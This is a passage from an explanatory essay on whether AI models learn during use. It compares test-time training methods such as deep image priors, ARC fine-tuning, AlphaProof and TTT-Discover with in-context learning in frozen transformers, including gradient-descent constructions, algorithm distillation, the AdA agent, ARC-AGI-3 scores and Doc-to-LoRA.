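If half of the pixels are missing, the loss counts only the other half. Adjusting the pixels directly would leave the missing ones unchanged, because they don't affect the loss. But the network uses the same weights to produce many parts of the picture, so fitting the surviving pixels also changes the missing ones, often bringing them close to the original. *DeepRED* (2019), which builds on this method, says that "this training is the recovery process".

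Ulyanov and colleagues also used the method to enlarge pictures to four times their width and height. On a standard set of five pictures, its squared error was roughly 30% lower than that of bicubic interpolation, a formula that fills in new pixels from their neighbors. The error of a network trained on a large collection of pictures was about 40% lower still. The untrained network can continue a texture into a gap, but Ulyanov and colleagues don't expect it to fill in a missing face, because it has no information about what faces look like.

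When the goal is to remove damage from the whole picture, someone also has to stop the training in time. In one example, the picture was mostly clean after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the network had reproduced the damage too. The loss was lower the more closely the output matched the damaged picture, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The architecture also matters. Deeper networks filled gaps better, but adding connections that skip layers, which often help networks recognize objects, made the results much worse.

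### Adapting a model that already has training

Most test-time training on ARC starts from a pretrained model, as in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues. Their system makes altered copies of a puzzle's worked examples and trains a language model on them before it answers. The copies are commonly made by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colors. With eight rotations and reflections, for instance, three examples become 24. CompressARC has the same symmetries in its architecture, whereas these systems put them in the training data.

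In *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman compare a model trained on each test puzzle with the same model left frozen. They first had the frozen model answer several altered versions of each puzzle, reversed the alterations in its answers and took a vote, which raised its accuracy on ARC's private puzzles 2.6-fold. Training the model on each puzzle's examples raised accuracy a further threefold. The frozen model could adapt to the examples only through in-context learning, so changing the weights evidently added a great deal.

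It is less clear how much the model learns from the puzzle itself. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes test-time training as "shallow recombination" of building blocks that the model acquired in pretraining. On this view, gradient descent selects and combines abilities the model already has. CompressARC has no pretrained abilities to recombine, but some of its ability to solve the puzzle may come from its hand-designed layers.

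Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in both the 2024 and 2025 ARC Prize competitions. The 2025 winner solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version on which CompressARC gets 4%. The winning team also relied heavily on training the model beforehand with synthetic puzzles it had generated.

### When a checker can confirm the answer

Nothing in an ARC puzzle can confirm the unknown grid, because rules that predict different grids may all fit the worked examples. Other problems come with a way to check any proposed solution. For example, someone who tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit padlock will open it without generalizing, and will know the code is right when the lock opens. If the lock also showed how many digits were correct, earlier attempts could guide later ones and speed up the search, but the person would still confirm the code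 by opening the lock.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained it similarly to AlphaZero, but to prove theorems instead of win games (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). According to Nature Asia (2025), its training data included 80 million mathematical statements that a computer had translated into formal language.

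For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again before it answers. It generates millions of variants of the problem and learns by trying to prove them. For example, a variant of a theorem about all whole numbers might cover only even numbers. Lean, the proof checker, only accepts or rejects a proof, so AlphaProof gets no reward to learn from when it fails to prove the original theorem. The variants help because some are easier, and AlphaProof can learn from proving those.

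This training helps only if what the network learns from the variants carries over to the original theorem, so it involves generalization. But a proof that Lean accepts is valid however AlphaProof found it, whereas CompressARC's answer is an inference that could be wrong.

AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result equivalent to a silver medal. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this took several days of computation. The score doesn't show how much the variants contributed, because it also reflects the earlier training and the geometry program.

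### Training on one open problem

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a language model on problems whose best solutions nobody knows. Their method, TTT-Discover, aims to solve one problem "rather than generalize to other problems". It starts with gpt-oss-120b, a pretrained model from OpenAI, and runs 50 training steps with 512 attempts each, which costs about $500 per problem. A program scores every attempt, and reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards.

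Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximize the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the score and β controls how strongly the best attempts count. Suppose one model always scores 1, while another scores 3 on a tenth of its attempts and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With β = 5, however, their measure is 5 for the first model and about 12.7 for the second, so training favors the second. The method also saves earlier solutions and starts new attempts from promising ones.

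The researchers tested the parts separately on a contest to write the fastest program for running a calculation on graphics processors. Every run had the same number of attempts.

| Weights | Reuses earlier solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | No | 5,352 |
| Trained to favor the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| Frozen | Yes | 2,061 |
| Trained to raise the average score | Yes | 1,986 |
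| Trained to favor the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Reusing solutions made the largest difference, and training did little without it. Combined with reuse, training that favored the best attempts cut the time by about 40%. These figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The frozen model did better on a mathematical problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a number in the first set and a number in the second occurs too often. For the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} work well because the differences (−1, −2, 2 and 1) each occur only once. Mathematicians want to know how small the largest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n is very large. The best published upper bound was 0.380924. The frozen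 model lowered it to 0.380906 in 25,600 independent attempts, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. Anyone can verify these bounds by calculation, so their correctness doesn't depend on whether the model can do anything else.

A recent follow-up, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes to a solution, which takes less compute than training the much larger model that writes the solutions. In both methods, training is useful only if learning from earlier attempts improves later ones, which is also a kind of generalization, but within a single problem.

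Training on one problem can also help with others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning on a single problem from a mathematics dataset improved a model's performance on other problems from the same dataset. The model already had extensive pretraining, so training on the one problem may mainly have brought out abilities it already had.

### What the score leaves out

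In some of TTT-Discover's problems, the program that scores the attempts measures only part of what people want. During the processor contest, it timed solutions only on the H100 processor, but the winning solution also took about half as long as the best human entry on the A100. One biology problem was to remove noise from measurements of gene activity. The method trained on pancreas data, and its solution scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two other datasets, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method. These solutions had to generalize beyond the cases that determined the score. Training may have contributed little to the biology result, however, since a search with the frozen model reached 0.70 and 0.71.

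People supplied the scoring program for every problem, and sometimes a good solution to start from. The biology run began with the code of an existing method called MAGIC, and one run on a programming contest began with a program that would have placed fifth. Designers need to be able to recognize a better solution to such a problem, even if they don't know the answer. Eric Sun, an MIT professor who reviewed the biology result, warned that a better score on such tasks may not lead to new biological insights, which are difficult to measure.

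## Can a network with fixed weights carry out learning?

Test-time training changes a model's weights when a new problem arrives. A model with frozen weights can sometimes calculate the answer it would have given after such a change. A single transformer layer can do this for one step of gradient descent, and we can see how using the straight line from the opening example.

### A training step inside a layer

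Attention carries information from one token to another in a transformer. For every token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by each other token's key to get a score, then adds up the other tokens' values, each multiplied by its score. Before this sum, standard transformers apply a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them add up to 1. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) omits softmax, which gives linear attention.

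Suppose the input consists of the three points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the question (10, 0), where the 0 holds a place for the answer. Someone chooses the layer's weights so that each token's query and key are its x and its value is its y. The question then attends to the three examples:

| Example | Score (x × 10) | Value (y) | Score × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 10 | 2 | 20 |
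| (2, 4) | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| (3, 6) | 30 | 6 | 180 |

The products add up to 280. The layer multiplies this by a fixed number, here 1/30, and gets 9.33 as its answer.

One step of gradient descent leads to the same answer. With N examples and a step size of η, von Oswald and colleagues write the change in the weight as

Δw = −(η/N) × [(wx₁ − y₁)x₁ + … + (wx_N − y_N)x_N]

Their error measure is half the mean squared error, so η = 0.1 here corresponds to the step size of 0.05 used earlier. Starting from w = 0, the change in w is (0.1/3) × (2 + 8 + 18), or about 0.933, and the line y = 0.933x gives 9.33 at x = 10. Gradient descent adds up the products of x and y and then multiplies the total by 10, whereas the attention layer multiplies by 10 before adding.

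The layer also subtracts the new line's prediction from each y, so the examples become (1, 1.07), (2, 2.13) and (3, 3.20). A second layer with the same weights processes these new examples and raises the answer to 14.3, which matches the second step of gradient descent, where w was about 1.43. After ten such layers the answer is 19.96. If the original examples are (1, 5), (2, 10) and (3, 15) instead, the same ten layers give about 49.9. The network has fitted a different line to each set of examples using the same weights.

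### What training finds

A person could choose these weights by hand, so the construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a linear attention layer on regression problems, each with ten examples and its own randomly drawn rule, and no problem appeared twice. They then used 10,000 new problems to compare the trained layer with one step of gradient descent.

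The two made almost the same predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights did not increase the error. When the inputs were larger than any in training, both got worse to the same extent, which suggests that they work the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for a single layer of this kind and suitable regression data, the weights with the lowest possible error carry out one step of gradient descent.

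Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They behaved like a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up progress. With ordinary network layers in front of the attention layer, a network could fit both straight lines and sine curves.

The match was weaker for networks closer to real language models. A single layer of softmax attention with one head (one set of queries, keys and values) performed worse than gradient descent. Adding a second head helped, because the two heads largely cancelled the error that softmax introduces. Another experiment put each x and y in separate tokens, as text would. Two layers then made only as much progress as one step of gradient descent, apparently because the first layer was used to copy each y next to its x. Von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are limited to small transformers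 and simple regression problems, though they suspect that language models use similar mechanisms.

The construction also needs a layer for every step, so a network's depth limits how many steps it can run in one forward pass, as a commenter on Byrnes's argument pointed out. A network with 100 layers can run 100 steps, while AlphaZero's training took 700,000. Byrnes grants that a frozen model can imitate a few weight updates, citing von Oswald and colleagues.

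### Do real language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these experiments used networks trained specifically to do regression from examples. A language model learns to predict ordinary text, and its ability to use examples emerges along the way. The experiments show that a transformer can simulate gradient descent, but not that a language model does.

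They also found the constructed weights implausible. In a model the size of Meta's language model LLaMa-7B, more than 99.99% of the numbers in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer values close to zero. The fixed multiplier is also a problem because it would have to change with the number of examples, from 1/30 for three to 1/60 for six.

Shen and colleagues also argue that the frozen model responds to the order of examples differently from gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their gradients, so their order makes no difference. But when the researchers gave LLaMa-7B the same eight labelled news stories in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. Some variants of gradient descent are sensitive to order because they take examples one at a time, but the frozen model was more sensitive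 than those too.

Finally, they compared the two methods on four text-classification datasets, with one to eight examples. They either put the examples in the frozen model's input or trained the model on them and then tested it without them. The two methods produced different likely output words, and the frozen model was more accurate in most comparisons. Training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on the news stories, and training on 512 raised this to 69%, comparable to the frozen model's accuracy with far fewer examples.

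This is good evidence that LLaMa-7B was not doing the equivalent of ordinary training on the examples. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might carry out a smaller gradient descent, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". But their results don't support the claim that a frozen model learns nothing, because the model used eight examples better than gradient descent did, apparently by some other method.

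One candidate is ordinary least squares, the formula that gave w = 28/14 = 2 directly. A network that uses it doesn't need a layer for every step of gradient descent. Shen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Akyürek and co-workers found that small transformers trained on regression behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones behaved like ordinary least squares.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

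A model may also use the examples to identify a task it has already learned. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) analyzes a model whose training data are a mixture of many hidden tasks. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that such a model can then learn any of these tasks efficiently from examples in its input, with its weights unchanged. In this analysis, the examples serve more to identify the task than to teach the model a new one.

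The email sorter from the earlier section probably does some of both. It could already distinguish complaints from orders, but it can't have learned beforehand that this company calls complaints "Harbour".

Identifying a rule and learning one are also less distinct than they sound. In the three-bit example, six answers reduced 256 possible rules to four. A learner that starts with a list of all 256 and crosses out the ones that don't fit is only identifying a rule, and so is gradient descent when it picks one line of the form y = wx. The important differences are how long the list is and whether it includes the right rule. Byrnes made a similar point when a commenter suggested that in-context learning might approximate Bayesian inference, which weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence. He answered that such inference is limited by its set of hypotheses, and that he thinks a really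 new field of knowledge is far outside a language model's set.

### Context as a temporary change of weights

*Learning without training* (2025), by Dherin and colleagues, belongs to a line of work that treats context as equivalent to a change in the weights. The equivalence doesn't require the network to be running gradient descent. Suppose one weight in a frozen network is 3, and it multiplies an activation that is 2 when the model sees a new email alone, giving 6. With twenty labelled emails in front, attention changes the activation to 4, and the result is 12. For this email, adding the labelled emails has the same effect as leaving them out and doubling the weight to 6.

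For another email, the context might raise the activation from 5 to 6. The result is then 18, the same as if the activation had stayed at 5 and the weight had changed to 3.6. The equivalent weight change differs from email to email, whereas training would leave one new weight for all of them. This equivalence makes it hard to argue that only a change of weights can affect what a model does. It doesn't show that the effect of context is as useful as training, because a misleading context is also equivalent to a change of weights.

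### Learning from a record of learning

All of these experiments gave the model correct examples. Learning by trial and error is harder because the model has to discover which actions work. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to teach a transformer to do this by training it on records of other programs learning.

In Dark Room, one of the tasks Laskin and colleagues used, an agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid, sees only its own position, and gets a reward at a hidden goal. The researchers first trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, each on one task, and saved their complete histories, from their first attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer on these histories to predict the next action from the several episodes before it. To do this well, the transformer had to predict how an agent would improve.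 Finally, they froze its weights, gave it a new task and an empty context, and let it play.

The transformer's score rose from episode to episode. The researchers ran it for 1,000 episodes on the grid tasks and 160 on Watermaze, where the agent looks for a hidden platform in a three-dimensional maze. A version of Dark Room with an invisible key and an invisible door has 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and still came close to the best possible score.

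A control experiment shows that the histories mattered. When Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer only on the play of agents that had finished learning, it failed to explore or improve in most settings. The transformer also needed two to four episodes in its context to learn nearly optimally. As it plays, newer, better episodes replace old ones in the context. Something it learned in episode 10 can therefore still affect episode 500, as long as the transformer keeps acting on what it learned.

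The transformer needed less experience than the algorithms it had imitated, though those algorithms ended up with slightly higher scores. Byrnes finds this sort of evidence unconvincing. He compares it to watching a friend take an hour to beat the boss in a video game, then beating it yourself in five minutes with the same strategy. That would show that you had learned to beat the boss, not that you had learned to learn. In Dark Room, for instance, the transformer could do well by searching the grid and going back to wherever it last found a reward.

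The best reply in the paper comes from a simple gambling task with ten levers. Rewards were usually on odd-numbered levers in training and even-numbered ones in testing. In testing, the transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated, while a competing method did much worse than it had on familiar tasks. So the transformer had learned a way of finding good levers, not just a preference for odd ones. But it had copied this from the algorithm, and the paper reports no case where the transformer discovered a better strategy than any in the histories.

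### An agent that experiments

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA, an agent that learned to adapt through reinforcement learning, rather than by imitating learning histories, before its weights were frozen. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has rules about what happens when objects touch, and the agent may not know them in advance. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish on contact and leave a purple cube.

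AdA gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Training rewarded it across one to six trials, so experimenting in the first could increase its reward in the others. The researchers then froze the weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with up to 13 trials each. More trials raised its final score on over 80% of the tasks. It continued to improve beyond six trials, the most it had in training.

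In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA tried different combinations of objects in the first trials and sometimes ran into a dead end. Once it found the right pair, it fetched the two objects more directly in later trials. After eight trials, it did almost as well as a version of the agent trained on the test tasks.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved with practice at roughly the same rate. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. Only the people could solve a few of the tasks, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely came up in AdA's training. AdA solved some tasks that the people couldn't, probably because these required precise control.

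These results show that a frozen network can learn. AdA starts every trial with the same weights and in the same world, but it does better in later trials because of what happened in earlier ones. Training still had a large influence on what it could learn. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than those trained on a pool of 200 million. The architecture mattered too, since a recurrent network without attention adapted far less well. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning broadly, as any model's ability to adapt to and learn from its context, and AdA's adaptation fits that definition. The paper also notes that most research on in-context learning has covered only transformers trained to predict the next token.

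AdA's learning doesn't last, however. Its memory is wiped when it moves on to another task, so the longest test ended after less than nine minutes of experience.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests current language models in a similar way. Its tasks are games whose rules and goals the player has to work out while playing, and people can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best score among leading AI models at the time was 0.50%. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for the model of that name.

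In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game, passing on what happens and returning the model's moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Harness | What it supplies | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The same setup for models from any company | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

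The foundation uses the Standard score to compare models. Context management means deciding what to keep in a model's input, and in what form, as a long game fills it. Assuming the weights stayed fixed during play, as they normally do when a model is in use, the same model gained 37 points from a better arrangement of its own experience. Someone who counts only the weights as "the program" would have to say that both scores belong to the same program, and that it learned nothing in either test.

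A high score shows that the model can gather information about an unfamiliar game and use it. It is weaker evidence of how much of that ability comes from training. The improvement between March and September was from one model to another, and developers knew from March what kind of game to expect. This is why Chollet distinguishes what is new to a system from what is new to its developers.

### Writing the context into the weights

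When a game or a conversation ends, a frozen model keeps nothing unless somebody saves the text. Some recent methods, such as Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (February 2026), instead save the context as a small set of weights.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, which together contain only 65,536. Developers usually find these numbers by gradient descent. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes in a document and produces the correction almost at once, without a training run for that document.

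The correction can stay in place after the document has left the input, so the information lasts. The claim that nothing lasts is therefore true of a frozen model on its own, but not of every system built around one. A user could always save the text and paste it in again, but a correction to the weights takes up no space in the input. But the model is no longer strictly frozen, so people who think lasting learning requires new weights can count Doc-to-LoRA as evidence for their view.

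It also bears on Byrnes's claim that the only practical way to find out where millions of weight updates lead is to carry them out. The commenter who told him about Doc-to-LoRA said that hypernetworks can predict, with reasonable accuracy, the result of the first few thousand steps of gradient descent on a wide variety of problems. If so, shortcuts exist for more than straight-line paths, though a few thousand steps are far short of millions. Byrnes said the ideas were cool but weren't what he means by real continual learning. Another commenter asked whether a much larger correction, updated repeatedly, might qualify, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence either way.

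### The test of depth

The claim that frozen models learn nothing deep has not been refuted, mostly because the experiments so far don't test it. As of March 2026, according to Byrnes, nobody had tried his test of giving a linear algebra textbook to a frozen model trained without the subject, and none of the experiments above is a close substitute. AdA had minutes to find out which objects react with each other. The ARC-AGI-3 games are new to the player, but people can work them out by playing, so they presumably don't require months of learning new concepts that build on one another. The closest thing to a negative result is AdA's failure with the tool, which suggests that more trials don't help much when the necessary idea is nearly absent from training, although this result comes from one small agent in 2023.

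The linear-algebra test would be hard to run well, because so much of modern science and programming depends on linear algebra that removing everything derived from it would also remove a lot of other knowledge. Byrnes suggests using only texts from before linear algebra existed, but there are far fewer of those, and a model trained on them might fail because it was weak in general. Researchers would need a second model, trained on the same texts plus the textbook, to see whether changing the weights made the difference.

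Byrnes also described a test that is easier to run. It resembles his Atari example but stops the recording well before the original program reaches its best play. If the frozen transformer had learned how to learn, its score should keep rising past anything in the recording.

A commenter thought a paper on general-purpose in-context learning agents had already shown this, because one of its graphs shows the frozen network performing far above its teacher. Byrnes replied that the graph covers only the first 31 episodes. The teacher had probably trained for much longer, so the network could have copied the teacher's better play from later episodes. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph.
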